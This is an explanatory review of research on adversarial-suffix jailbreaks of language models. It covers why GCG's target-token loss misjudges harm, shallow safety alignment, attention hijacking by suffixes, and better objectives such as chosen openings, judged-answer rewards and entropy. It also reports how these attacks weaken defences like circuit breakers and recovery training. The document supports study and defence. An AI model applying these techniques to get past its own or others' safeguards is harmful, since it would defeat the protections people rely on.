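The template didn't help on Claude 2.1, an older model. With GPT-4 as the judge, prefilling succeeded on 16 per cent of requests without the template and 14 per cent with it. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scored the answers obtained with the template by searching for refusal phrases instead, the success rate was 68 per cent. So on at least 54 per cent of requests, the answer contained no stock refusal phrase but fell short of GPT-4's top score. Even the 14 per cent may be too high, since they found that GPT-4 wrongly counted several of this model's answers as jailbreaks.

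### Unrelated answers and incoherent text

Andriushchenko and colleagues also attacked open models with a simpler search than GCG. Their search changes a few neighbouring tokens of the suffix at random and keeps the change if "Sure" becomes more likely as the first word of the answer. They normally used 25-token suffixes and tested other lengths on Gemma-7B with a limit of 1,000 steps.

With long suffixes of around 60 tokens, the model often wrote "Sure" and then answered an unrelated request. Zou and colleagues rejected a one-word target with this failure in mind. Andriushchenko and colleagues don't say how many answers were off-topic. The 60-token suffixes had the lowest success rate of all the lengths tested, although at least one other length made "Sure" less likely on average. But longer suffixes also made "Sure" harder to reach on average, so off-topic answers explain only part of the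 drop in success.

Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that length alone isn't the problem. Doubling the suffix from 20 to 40 tokens didn't clearly reduce success on any of their four models. Their target restated the request, which makes it harder for a suffix to reach a low loss while immediately changing the subject. But 40 tokens is well short of 60, and the two experiments used different models, so they don't isolate the effect of the target.

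Incoherent text is harder to classify because incoherence is a matter of degree. A few broken words don't make an answer harmless if the rest is usable. Tan and colleagues give an answer from GPT-OSS-20B as an example of harmful behaviour, although it contains a stray fragment of code and several garbled headings.

A defence can also produce incoherent text. In *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) retrained a Mistral model with circuit breakers, the defence described in the previous section. The model learned to write gibberish instead of refusing, even when a harmless request sounded dangerous. Gibberish after an attack therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the adversarial suffix confused the model.

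### Newer models and models that reason first

Fewer detailed counts exist for newer models, and some come from attacks that don't minimise a loss. *MetaBreak* (2025) reports a sample of 190 failed attacks on several models. Of the answers, 28.4 per cent were direct refusals, 17.9 per cent gave some harmful content before turning to warnings or advice, and 38.9 per cent continued the conversation with only harmless guidance. As with Gemma-2, refusals were a minority of the failures. The partly harmful answers don't fit neatly into the types above because they include some harmful content.

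*InfoFlood* (2025), whose attack rewords requests, describes another way models reinterpret a request. The model discusses the task instead of doing it, for instance by writing a news article about how to write a news article.

Many recent models write out their reasoning between two markers before giving a final answer. This complicates the attack, because the model's output now begins with its reasoning. A low loss on a target at the start of the output means that the model will begin its reasoning with "Sure, here is", but the final answer could still be a refusal.

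Tan and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B, a model of this kind, rarely used stock refusal phrases in its reasoning, so searching for them was useless as a measure of success. GPT-4o classified only 4.0 per cent of its answers to AdvBench requests as harmful, compared with 12.3 per cent for a set of coding requests. A large majority of the answers were therefore neither stock refusals nor harmful, but Tan and colleagues don't break them down further. Their search was also small, with 100 candidates per step and 200 steps, so many of the attacks may have failed because the loss was still high.

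Kim and colleagues describe the failures of a reasoning model in more detail. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason about safety using reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers and the training rewards the better ones. They then attacked it with GCG on HarmBench requests, placing the target directly after the marker that opens the reasoning because aiming at the final answer would have taken too much computation.

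They observed three abnormal patterns:

- The model wrote a harmful answer where its reasoning should have been, then closed the reasoning and wrote a second, safe answer.
- The model began to comply where its reasoning should have been, but switched to a refusal right after the opening. It never closed the reasoning.
- The model began to reason and never finished. In the example they print, it recognised the request as dangerous and declined to help without ever reaching a separate final answer.

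In the first pattern, the model wrote the target and the harmful content the attack aimed for, but still refused in its final answer. This has no counterpart in a model that answers directly. The second pattern is the familiar agreement followed by refusal, but it occurs in the reasoning.

Kim and colleagues counted how often the model closed its reasoning, but not how often each pattern occurred. Under GCG, the model closed its reasoning in 69 per cent of outputs. The HarmBench judge rated 93 per cent of those safe, compared with 84 per cent of the outputs where the reasoning stayed open. These figures imply that about 10 per cent of the attacks succeeded. A version of the model that had learned to reason by imitating written examples closed its reasoning in 92 per cent of outputs, but about 18 per cent of the attacks on it succeeded. The attack therefore disrupted the first model's reasoning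 more often but produced harmful output less often.

These rates depend on which part of the output counts as the answer. When the model closed its reasoning, the judge scored only the text after the closing marker, so an output that followed the first pattern counted as safe. For one request, the model wrote a complete numbered guide in its reasoning and then refused. A user would see only the refusal if the software hides the reasoning, but an attacker could read the guide if the software shows the reasoning or if they run the model on their own computer.

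## Why can the loss be low while the answer is harmless?

A low-loss attack sometimes fails because the model never writes the target opening. The loss is averaged over the target's tokens, so it can be low even when one of them is very unlikely. In other cases the model writes the opening and then continues with something harmless. The loss doesn't measure what comes after the opening.

### The model never writes the opening

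Teacher forcing scores each target token as if the model had already written the ones before it. When generating an answer, the model instead continues from the tokens it has actually picked. If it starts with "Sorry", it no longer matters how likely the rest of the target would have been after "Sure".

The table compares two prompts for the same 20-token target, using invented probabilities.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
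|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first target token | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Probability of each of the other 19 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean loss per token | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| Summed loss | 3.19 | 4.46 |
| Chance that sampling gives the target's first token | 5% | 80% |
| Chance that sampling gives the whole target | 4.1% | 1.2% |

Prompt A has the lower loss, so GCG would keep A and discard B. But B is 16 times as likely to make the model open with the target's first token. With greedy decoding, B produces the whole target, because every target token has a probability above one half. A almost certainly doesn't, because it gives the first target token a probability of only 5 per cent. After a harmful request, much of the remaining 95 per cent is likely to be on the first words of a refusal, and greedy decoding then picks one of those.

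The loss measures how likely the exact target is, and under sampling A is still more likely than B to produce those 20 tokens. But an attacker doesn't need the exact wording. Most answers sampled from B start with the right word and differ from the target later, perhaps with "here's" in place of "here is", and many of them could still comply.

The later tokens of a target are often easy to predict. After "Sure, here is", the usual target repeats the request, whose words are already in the prompt. Yet each of those tokens counts as much in the loss as the first one. Suppose a target has 20 tokens, and the first has a probability of 0.05 while the other 19 have 0.95 each. Raising the 19 easy tokens to 0.99 lowers the summed loss by 0.78, while doubling the first token's probability to 0.10 lowers it by 0.69. Between these two changes, GCG would select the one that raises the easy tokens' probabilities,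 leaving the refusal as likely as before.

Liao and Sun found this pattern in real suffixes for Llama-2-7B-Chat that had a low loss but failed. They ranked each target token against all the other tokens the model could have written at that position. Almost every target token was at or near the top, but the first ranked much lower, and the model opened with a refusal instead. Liao and Sun relate this to exposure bias, a known problem that arises because language models are trained only on correct earlier text but must continue from their own choices, including bad ones, when they generate text.

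Zhou and colleagues call the same problem token shift and suggest that it explains why the lowest-loss suffix was not the most successful in their pilot experiment. That experiment compared success with the average loss, so it doesn't isolate the first token. Liao and Sun examined the first token separately, but only for suffixes that failed. A stronger test would check whether the first token was more likely with successful suffixes than with failed ones of similar loss. Liao and Sun also tried giving the early tokens more weight during the search, but report that this didn't eliminate the failures.

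### The model writes the opening, but no harm follows

Every harmful answer either begins with the target opening or doesn't, which gives the formula from the first section:

P(harm) = P(opening) × P(harm | opening) + P(no opening) × P(harm | no opening)

The summed target-token loss is −log P(opening). It contains no information about the other terms.

A prompt with a lower loss can therefore produce less harmful output than one with a higher loss. Suppose answers without the opening are never harmful, so the last term is zero.

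| | P(opening) | Loss | P(harm given opening) | P(harm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt C | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| Prompt D | 0.3 | 1.20 | 0.6 | 0.18 |

D is twice as likely as C to produce a harmful answer, although D's loss is much higher. Optimising C further would hardly help, because even with a loss of zero it would produce a harmful answer only 10 per cent of the time, unless the search also happened to raise P(harm | opening).

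The last term may not be zero in practice. Prompt B, for example, rarely produces the exact 20-token target under sampling, so nearly all the harm it causes would come from answers that the formula counts as lacking the target opening.

Zhu and colleagues distinguish the incomplete and unfaithful answers in their 800 labelled attacks from the first-token problem, because these failures occur even after the model has produced the target. Newer models fail in this way more often, and the researchers suggest that these models may have had deeper safety training, perhaps including examples that begin with the openings attackers use.

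### Safety training and the first few tokens

Whether a harmful answer follows a compliant opening depends partly on how safety training changed the model. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that it mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. In the extreme case, training reduces the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the rest of the answer certain once that token is in place. Such a model would look perfectly safe in ordinary use, but it would give the full harmful answer to anyone who got past the first token. P(harm | opening) would be high whatever the prompt, so the target-token loss would be a good guide to harm.

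Qi and colleagues tested the idea on 330 harmful requests from a benchmark called HEx-PHI, with GPT-4 as the judge. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 per cent of the time. They then prefilled answers with "I apologize, but I cannot" for the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which have had no safety training. The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6 to 2.1 per cent for Llama-2 and from 85.4 to 1.0 per cent for Gemma. A base model has learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Safety training can therefore produce most of the desired behaviour just by making those first words likely.

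To check whether training takes this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of the safety-trained models with those of their base versions at each position in a set of prewritten harmful answers. The KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, was much larger over the first few tokens than later, so deep inside a harmful answer the trained models predicted nearly the same next words as the base models.

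Prefilling gave similar results. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1 per cent of cases, rising to 57.0 per cent with 40 tokens. They took the tokens from real harmful answers, which may make a harmful continuation more likely than a stock phrase like "Sure, here is" would. Yet even with 40 tokens, more than 40 per cent of the continuations were harmless. Resistance later in the answer could explain some of these, but the base model, which had no safety training, had also given harmless answers to about a third of the requests.

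In another experiment, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5 to 88.9 per cent. When they added a penalty that kept the model's predictions close to the original model's, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly for the rest, the rate rose only to 4.6 per cent. Much of this model's safety seemed to depend on the first few words of its answers.

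Qi and colleagues trace the problem to the training data. People who write example answers don't normally start helping with a harmful request and then refuse. Reinforcement learning rewards the model based on its own answers. Once nearly all of these start with a refusal, training hardly ever penalises what the model would write after a compliant opening. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues more broadly that the common training methods all give early tokens a stronger training signal because those tokens influence every later prediction. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) instead emphasises that a model's text stays consistent with what it has already written, and suggests that this makes the model vulnerable to more than attacks on the opening.

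### Training a model to recover

If shallow training leaves P(harm | opening) high, training on later parts of the answer should lower it. Qi and colleagues tried this on Llama-2-7B-Chat with 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, they trained the model to refuse from the start. The rest of the time, they gave it 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and trained it to switch to the refusal at that point, often mid-sentence. They also mixed in ordinary requests to keep the model useful.

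The table gives attack success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens (HEx-PHI) | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens (HEx-PHI) | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| GCG (HEx-PHI) | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG (AdvBench) | 65.6 | 19.0 |

Prefilling nearly stopped working, which is direct evidence that training can reduce the harm that follows a compliant start. The training lowered the model's score on a test of general helpfulness only slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

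The training reduced GCG's success rate less, especially on HEx-PHI, where it only halved. This isn't surprising, because the training examples closely resembled a prefilling attack. It is unclear how much of GCG's decline came from the model's new ability to recover. Half the training consisted of ordinary refusals, which may simply have made the target opening harder to reach.

These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and later work suggests that the depth of safety training varies. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer in three models. With standard DPO, a method that trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, suppression at positions 20 to 100 averaged 3.3. Training in stages with DPO raised the average to 9.0, and the resulting models also resisted prefilling better. This is consistent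 with Qi and colleagues' result, but staged training also affected the early tokens, so the better resistance may not come only from the later ones.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) reports that, in a model trained to assess a request before replying, the effect of safety training was spread over the written assessment rather than concentrated on the first token. The effect peaked around the token that states the decision and was small in the text that followed. An attack that forced a decision to comply might therefore face little resistance afterwards.

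A model may also continue a harmful answer even though its internal activations carry a usable signal that the answer is harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that these activations separate harmful from harmless answers more clearly as the answer gets longer. The signal is weak at the ordinary words of the answer but strong when the researchers insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn.

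*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) proposes that alignment is shallow in another sense. In OLMo-3, the model it tests causally, the decision to refuse depends on a narrow internal feature for harm rather than on the model's broader representation of morality. Llama 3.1 is an exception because its refusals depend on broader moral content. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, warns that the evidence for shallow alignment comes from selected models and settings. That evidence doesn't show that safety training is only a filter added to an otherwise unchanged model.

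### What a suffix changes besides the opening

P(harm | opening) also depends on the prompt, which includes the adversarial suffix. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* found that most GCG suffixes for Gemma2-2B-it still help the attack when the opening is prefilled. If safety training affected only the first words of the response, prefilling them would remove all resistance, and the suffixes would give no further help.

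To see how the suffixes have this further effect, the researchers examined attention, the part of a language model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. In a chat, the suffix ends the user's message, and a few marker tokens then open the assistant's turn. The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked attention from the suffix to different parts of the text that followed. The attack almost always failed when they blocked attention to the marker tokens, but only occasionally when they blocked attention to the opening of the answer.

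The attacks may have failed only because the suffix needs the markers to produce "Sure". To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with a compliant opening already in place. For most suffixes, blocking attention to the markers still made more than 60 per cent of successful attacks fail, so the information passed from the suffix to the markers affects the answer well beyond its first words.

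They also did the reverse, using 300 pairs of successful and failed attacks on the same request. In each pair, they copied the attention output at the marker tokens from the successful attack into the failed one. In most cases the model now gave a harmful answer, even though the failed prompt was unchanged. Extending the copying to the first few tokens of the answer raised that share slightly.

Averaged over the upper half of the model's layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times as much influence on the markers as ordinary text or handwritten jailbreaks in the same position, and the harmful request had much less influence than usual. The study calls this hijacking. The model can still use the request directly when it writes the answer, which may be why the answer can stay on topic.

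Suffixes that hijacked the markers more strongly also tended to work on more requests. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was clearest. The relationship held even among attempts that ended in refusal, so it isn't just a by-product of success. Even when several suffixes all fail on a request, differences in how strongly they hijack the markers can therefore help predict how well they work on other requests.

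The researchers also weakened the strongest 1 per cent of attention links from the user's message to the markers. They tested this on GCG prompts chosen so that about 60 per cent succeeded, as judged by a StrongREJECT classifier. The success rate fell to 9 per cent on Gemma2-2B, 16 per cent on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 24 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B, while general performance fell by about 2 percentage points or less. The main analysis covers a single small model, but this result suggests the mechanism matters in other models too.

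A suffix that overrides the request's influence may both make "Sure" more likely and weaken a later refusal. Lowering the loss would then often raise P(harm | opening) too. But this may not hold for a particular suffix, and two suffixes with the same loss can differ in how strongly they hijack the markers.

### When hidden reasoning comes before the answer

In a model that reasons first, the opening of the final answer depends on the reasoning the model happens to write. Its probability is an average over all possible reasoning texts:

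P(answer opening | prompt) = sum of P(reasoning | prompt) × P(answer opening | prompt, reasoning)

The true probability of the target opening is a sum over every reasoning text the model could write, which has far too many terms to compute. An attacker can fix one reasoning text, place the target after it and compute the loss there, but the result applies only to that text. Suppose that 10 per cent of a model's reasoning texts lead it to comply, and that the target opening has a probability of 0.95 after those texts and 0.01 after the rest. The loss is 0.05 when measured after a compliant text, but the true probability of the opening is only about 0.10, which corresponds to a loss of 2.26.

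Differences of this kind occur in real models. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) tested four open reasoning models on 1,946 harmful and borderline requests. Each model generated five reasoning texts per request and five final answers per reasoning text, and StrongREJECT scored the answers for compliance. Scores varied much less among answers that followed the same reasoning text. For GPT-OSS-20B, their average standard deviation was 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, although this model refuses so often that its scores varied little overall.

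They then looked at 32 requests per model whose outcome depended heavily on the reasoning. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, the first few sentences of the reasoning usually determined the outcome. For one request about identity theft, two opening sentences differed mainly in whether they presented the request as the model's own question or as something a user had asked. Over 15 answers each, the average compliance score was 0.98 after the first sentence and 0.00 after the second. The same two sentences had similar effects on a Qwen model also trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

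GPT-OSS-20B settled on an outcome more gradually than the distilled Llama model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* also reports that arguments could turn GPT-OSS-20B's firm refusal into compliance or make it refuse a harmless request. A low loss on the first words of the reasoning is therefore likely to be weaker evidence about the final answer for GPT-OSS-20B than for the Llama model.

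Kim and colleagues avoided the sum by aiming GCG at the start of the reasoning, although harmful text there didn't always lead to a harmful final answer. They expect that aiming at the final answer with the same computation would work much less well as long as the reasoning stayed intact, but they did not test this. They also suggest a different target, the beginning of a reasoning text that leads to a harmful answer. The results from the distilled models make it plausible that the loss on such a target would predict harm better than the loss on "Sure, here is". There seems to be no published test of this, or of how well the loss on a final answer predicts harm when the reasoning is free to vary.

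## Do attacks with another objective find harm that the usual loss misses?

If an attack on a model rarely succeeds, either the model is hard to jailbreak or the attack has a poor objective. Researchers can tell these apart by changing the objective while keeping the model, requests, search method and judge the same. If the success rate rises, the model could already produce those harmful answers, and the earlier rate was low because of the objective. If it doesn't rise, the test shows little, because another objective might do better.

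Real comparisons are rarely this simple. Some new objectives need more computation at each step, and some use a judge during the search, so the judge's mistakes can affect the result.

### More weight on the first tokens

The mildest change keeps the target string but counts its early tokens more heavily, because a low average loss can hide an unlikely first token. In 2024 Zhou and colleagues gave the token at position i of an H-token target the weight

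w(i) = 0.5 + 0.5 cos(πi / 2H)

which falls from nearly 1 at the first token to 0.5 at the last. Each token's −log p is multiplied by its weight before the sum is taken. (The formula in the paper multiplies the probabilities themselves by the weights. That would only add a constant to the loss, so it is probably a slip.)

The weighting is too weak to change GCG's choice in the previous section's example, where prompt A had a lower summed loss than prompt B (3.19 against 4.46) but a much less likely first token. With the weights, the losses are 3.14 and 3.60, so GCG would still choose A. To reverse the order, the first token would have to count about 1.5 times as much as each of the others, but it counts only about 1.25 times their average.

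Zhou and colleagues also added a penalty for refusals, −log(1 − q), where q is the probability of a token from a stock refusal phrase. A factor α sets the penalty's strength. They reasoned that refusals vary less in wording than harmful answers, so an attacker can list them in advance.

They tested the combined loss on JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, using one suffix for all requests and one answer per request. On Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-13B, they report more successes than plain GCG for every α they tried. The weighting seems to help by itself, because these values included zero, which leaves only the weighting. The size of this effect is hard to judge because the results are plotted without exact values. On two easier models, Vicuna-7B and a Mistral model, both attacks succeeded on nearly all AdvBench requests, which left little room for improvement.

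Liao and Sun's experiment and a later result both suggest that changing the weight of early tokens has little effect. In the attack described below, Geisler and colleagues give the first token five times the weight of the 128th, and they report that this made no pivotal difference.

### Openings chosen for each model

Zhu and colleagues kept the form of the loss but changed the target string. In a simple test on Llama-3, which often begins its answers with "Here", they replaced "Sure, here" with "Here" in the targets and ran GCG again. The final loss was lower and the success rate was higher.

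Their full method, AdvPrefix, chooses an opening for each model and request. It scores each candidate on how likely the model is to produce it before the attack, and on how often a harmful answer follows when the opening is prefilled. For the second score, the model continues the opening 25 times and a judge checks the results. The two scores estimate the terms on the right of this equation:

log[P(opening) × P(harm | opening)] = log P(opening) + log P(harm | opening)

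The left side is the log-probability of a harmful answer that begins with the opening. Zhu and colleagues multiply the second term by 20, so doubling the rate of harmful continuations makes up for an opening that is initially about a million (2²⁰) times less likely. This heavy weight makes sense because GCG can later make an unlikely opening much more likely but does not directly optimise the text that follows it.

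They also tried four openings at once. The loss is then the negative logarithm of the openings' total probability, so it is low when the model is likely to start with any one of them. This has the same form as the oracle objective, with four openings in place of all harmful answers.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the paper's abstract reports a rise from 14 to 80 per cent, while its introduction reports a rise from 16 to 70 per cent for a different version of the attack. All the rates below are percentages averaged over four GCG runs for each of the same 50 AdvBench requests, with greedy decoding and the Llama-3.1-70B judge described earlier.

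| What GCG optimises | Usual target | One chosen opening | Four chosen openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-token suffix | 12.8 | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| 40-token suffix | 16.4 | 69.7 | 70.0 |
| Whole 40-token prompt | 14.1 | 79.5 | not reported |

The gain extends beyond GCG. A chosen opening raised the success rate of the attack that writes 200-token prompts from 5 to 78 per cent on Llama-3.

Fewer refusals explain only part of the improvement. The next table covers GCG with 40-token suffixes and one chosen opening. Its last two columns, calculated from the published failure rates, give successes as a percentage of answers that weren't direct refusals.

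| Model | Success: usual target | Success: chosen opening | Success if not refused: usual target | Success if not refused: chosen opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 26.1 | 38.6 | 52 | 83 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 16.4 | 69.7 | 26 | 79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 16.5 | 53.5 | 32 | 62 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 9.5 | 51.0 | 10 | 57 |

With the chosen opening, attacks on Llama-2 and Gemma-2 succeeded more often, even though direct refusals became slightly more common. Unfaithful answers, in which the model reinterpreted the request or went off topic, fell from 24 to 8 per cent on Llama-2 and from 74 to 33 per cent on Gemma-2.

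The same judge helped choose the openings and scored the final answers. An opening that led it to overrate answers could raise measured success without making the answers more harmful. But Zhu and colleagues found similar relative gains with three other judges, so overrating probably doesn't explain most of the improvement.

Zhu and colleagues also asked a judge to compare each answer with one from a model without safety training and pick the more harmful. The judge picked the attacked model's answer about 10 per cent of the time when the attack used the usual target, and 30 to 50 per cent of the time when it used chosen openings. Part of this increase is probably because fewer attacks failed, rather than because the successful ones produced more harmful answers. They add that none of the answers contained materially harmful information that wasn't already available online.

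### Rewarding judged answers

Some attacks go beyond the opening by using the model's internal activations, for example by making them resemble those of a model without safety training. In February 2025 Geisler and colleagues instead proposed scoring the answers the model actually writes. A judge gives each answer a reward R between 0 and 1, and the attack looks for the prompt with the highest expected reward:

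E[R] = sum of p(answer | prompt) × R(answer) over all answers

If R is the probability that an answer is harmful, this sum is the P(harmful) of the oracle objective.

Minimising the usual target-token loss is a special case of maximising expected reward, in which the judge scores only the opening of the answer. If R is 1 for every answer that begins with the target string and 0 for all others, the expected reward is P(opening), and maximising it is the same as minimising the target-token loss.

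Geisler and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the gradient. Their method, REINFORCE, is a standard technique from reinforcement learning. It estimates the gradient of the expected reward by sampling answers and averaging

R(answer) × gradient of log p(answer | prompt)

If the target string is always the only "sample" and its reward is 1, the gradient reduces to that of log p(target | prompt). GCG uses the same gradient with the opposite sign.

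Because random samples are usually all refusals at first, Geisler and colleagues use up to four answers of different kinds at each step:

- a seed answer, normally the usual target string and its continuation
- the model's greedy answer
- one random answer
- the most likely harmful answer found so far, if there is one

The program compares each answer's reward with the average of the others. If three answers have rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2, the differences are 0.75, −0.45 and −0.30. The search then favours prompts that make the first answer more likely and the other two less likely. The original seed text always gets a reward of at least 0.5, so the usual target still influences the search.

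The experiment compared the two objectives on 200 HarmBench requests, using both GCG and projected gradient descent (PGD), which adjusts the prompt as continuous numbers and then converts it back into tokens. The HarmBench judge scored one greedily decoded answer per request, of up to 512 tokens. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Model | GCG: usual target | GCG: judged answers | PGD: usual target | PGD: judged answers |
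|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57 | 88 | 56 | 82 |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63 | 87 | 54 | 84 |
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 56 | 17 | 22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35 | 73 | 57 | 69 |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86 | 95 | 87 | 94 |

GCG's success rate on Llama 3 rose from 35 to 73 per cent. The starting rate is much higher than the 12.8 per cent that Zhu and colleagues measured with suffixes of the same length, but they used different requests and a judge stricter about incomplete and unfaithful answers.

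In one attack on Llama 3, a random answer was harmful at step 7, and the greedy answer became harmful at step 17. The loss on the usual target tokens fell until step 17, then rose while random answers became more harmful. GCG normally uses this loss to measure progress, so the rise would have suggested that the attack was getting worse.

Geisler and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered on Llama 3. Adding a random answer to the usual target left the success rate at around 35 per cent. Adding the most likely harmful answer found so far raised it to 56 per cent, and adding the greedy answer raised it to 73 per cent. Much of the gain therefore came from replacing a fixed target with harmful text that the model had already generated.

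In another test, they kept the usual gradient for proposing token swaps and used the new objective only to choose among the resulting prompts. This gave most of the benefit. Even with random swaps, choosing by the new objective beat ordinary GCG by a wide margin. This fits Liao and Sun's finding that GCG often tries a successful suffix and then discards it for one with a lower loss.

Each step with the new objective took between 2.6 and 13.2 seconds in one breakdown, compared with 1.3 seconds for ordinary GCG. To allow for this, Geisler and colleagues ran ordinary GCG for 5,000 steps instead of 500. On Llama 3, the new objective still did better for most running times, so extra computation probably doesn't explain the gain.

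### Circuit breakers

Circuit breakers, a defence published in 2024, retrain a model so that its internal activations are disrupted when it starts to produce harmful text. Geisler and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B with and without this defence. The table gives GCG's success rates in per cent.

| Objective | Without circuit breakers | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|
| Usual target | 35 | 2 |
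| AdvPrefix opening | 70 | 14 |
| Judged answers, usual target as seed | 73 | 23 |
| Judged answers, AdvPrefix opening as seed | 81 | 48 |
| Judged answers, earlier harmful answers as seed | not tested | 50 (selected requests) |

The abstract reports a rise from 2 to 50 per cent, but the two figures cover different sets of requests. For the 50 per cent figure, Geisler and colleagues used harmful answers from successful attacks on the undefended model as seeds, and counted only the requests for which they had such an answer. Without this selection, success rose from 2 to 23 per cent with the usual seed and to 48 per cent with the AdvPrefix opening.

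The choice of objective changes how strong the defence looks. With the usual target, circuit breakers cut the attack success rate from 35 to 2 per cent. With judged answers and an AdvPrefix seed, they cut it from 81 to 48 per cent, so the defence still helps, but far less than the first comparison suggests. Some of these successes may be of limited use to an attacker, since Geisler and colleagues note that the defended model often starts to stutter late in its answers.

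Beyer and colleagues later also found low success rates when they attacked the same kind of defended model using GCG with the usual loss. Even sampling 50 answers per request raised success only to 11 per cent. They used fewer requests and a different judge, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But Sabbaghi and colleagues' readable prompts succeeded much more often against this type of defence, which also suggests that GCG with the usual target misses many possible jailbreaks.

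### Exploiting the judge's mistakes

An attack that maximises a judge's score may find answers that the judge wrongly labels as harmful. Geisler and colleagues' GCG experiments used the HarmBench judge both to supply the rewards and to count the successes, so such mistakes would inflate the success rate.

Their PGD experiments allow a check, because one judge supplied the rewards (the reward judge) and another counted the successes (the test judge). For answers of 128 tokens, the reward judge counted more successes than the test judge, by an average over the five models of 3 percentage points with the usual target and 13 points with judged answers. On Gemma 1.1 2B, the gap grew from 8 to 26 points. On Llama 3, the test judge counted fewer successes with judged answers (48 per cent) than with the usual target (55 per cent).

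This is the pattern to expect if an attack exploits the reward judge's mistakes. But when the test judge scored 512-token answers, the new objective did better on all five models, as the earlier table shows. Exploitation may therefore explain some of the gain, but probably not all of it.

Geisler and colleagues saw no systematic problems with the judge in a random selection of successful attacks, but some of their examples are doubtful. One request asked how to download pirated files without getting caught. The judge counted the answer as harmful, although it told the user to choose legal files and avoid copyrighted ones. Other answers were parody or allegory, some of which Zhu and colleagues might have classified as unfaithful.

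### Fewer refusals, and a loss with no target string

As described earlier, Beyer and colleagues found that the REINFORCE attack, like ordinary GCG, mainly made the model refuse less often rather than making its answers more harmful, even though the attack rewards harmful answers. Fewer refusals alone could produce the doubled success rate on Llama 3, so the two results don't contradict each other.

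The reward may partly explain this pattern. Geisler and colleagues found that the HarmBench judge gave nearly all answers a score close to 0 or 1. Once an answer scores close to 1, making it more harmful barely raises the reward. The judge also often accepts incomplete and unfaithful answers, so improving those barely raises the reward either.

With the AdvPrefix objective, the answers that weren't refusals succeeded more often on all four models, so a different objective can do more than reduce refusals. This is compatible with Beyer and colleagues' finding because they followed each attack from its early steps to its later ones, while Zhu and colleagues compared the final results of two objectives. A better opening could make answers more harmful from the start, even if further optimisation then mostly reduces refusals.

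Beyer and colleagues also tested an objective with no target string at all. It maximises the entropy of the first token:

H = −sum of p(token) × log p(token)

The sum covers a set of allowed tokens, which excludes control tokens such as the one that ends an answer. Entropy is zero when one token is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Raising the entropy after a harmful request moves probability from the usual refusal to many other openings, without favouring any one of them.

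The table shows GCG's success rates (%) after 250 steps on the first 100 HarmBench requests, as judged by StrongREJECT. The last model is a Llama 2 with Qi and colleagues' recovery training.

| Model | 1 answer: usual target | 1 answer: entropy | 50 answers: usual target | 50 answers: entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 20 | 6 | 87 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37 | 29 | 79 | 84 |
| Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers | 2 | 1 | 11 | 7 |
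| Llama 2 7B, recovery-trained | 4 | 1 | 52 | 55 |

The usual target did better on every model with one answer per request. With 50, the two objectives were roughly equal except on the model with circuit breakers. The entropy objective also worked faster. After five steps, with 50 answers per request, it succeeded on 64 per cent of requests to Llama 3.1, compared with 46 per cent for the usual target.

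Sampling alone accounts for much of this success. Without any suffix, sampling 50 answers per request jailbroke Llama 3.1 on 46 per cent of requests, and sampling 1,000 raised this to 65 per cent. Five steps with the usual target therefore added nothing to what sampling alone achieved.

An attacker who can sample many answers may therefore not need a target string. Making refusals less certain is often enough, because some of the other answers will be harmful. The target string matters more when the attacker must succeed with a single answer.

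### Why a defence can look stronger than it is

The term "consistent objective" comes from a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues. They recommended adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested, and argued that these attacks need a consistent loss, meaning one whose improvement always makes the attack stronger. With an inconsistent loss, an attack can fail even if the search is perfect. Geisler and colleagues point out that earlier researchers often overestimated robustness because they didn't adapt their attacks to the defence.

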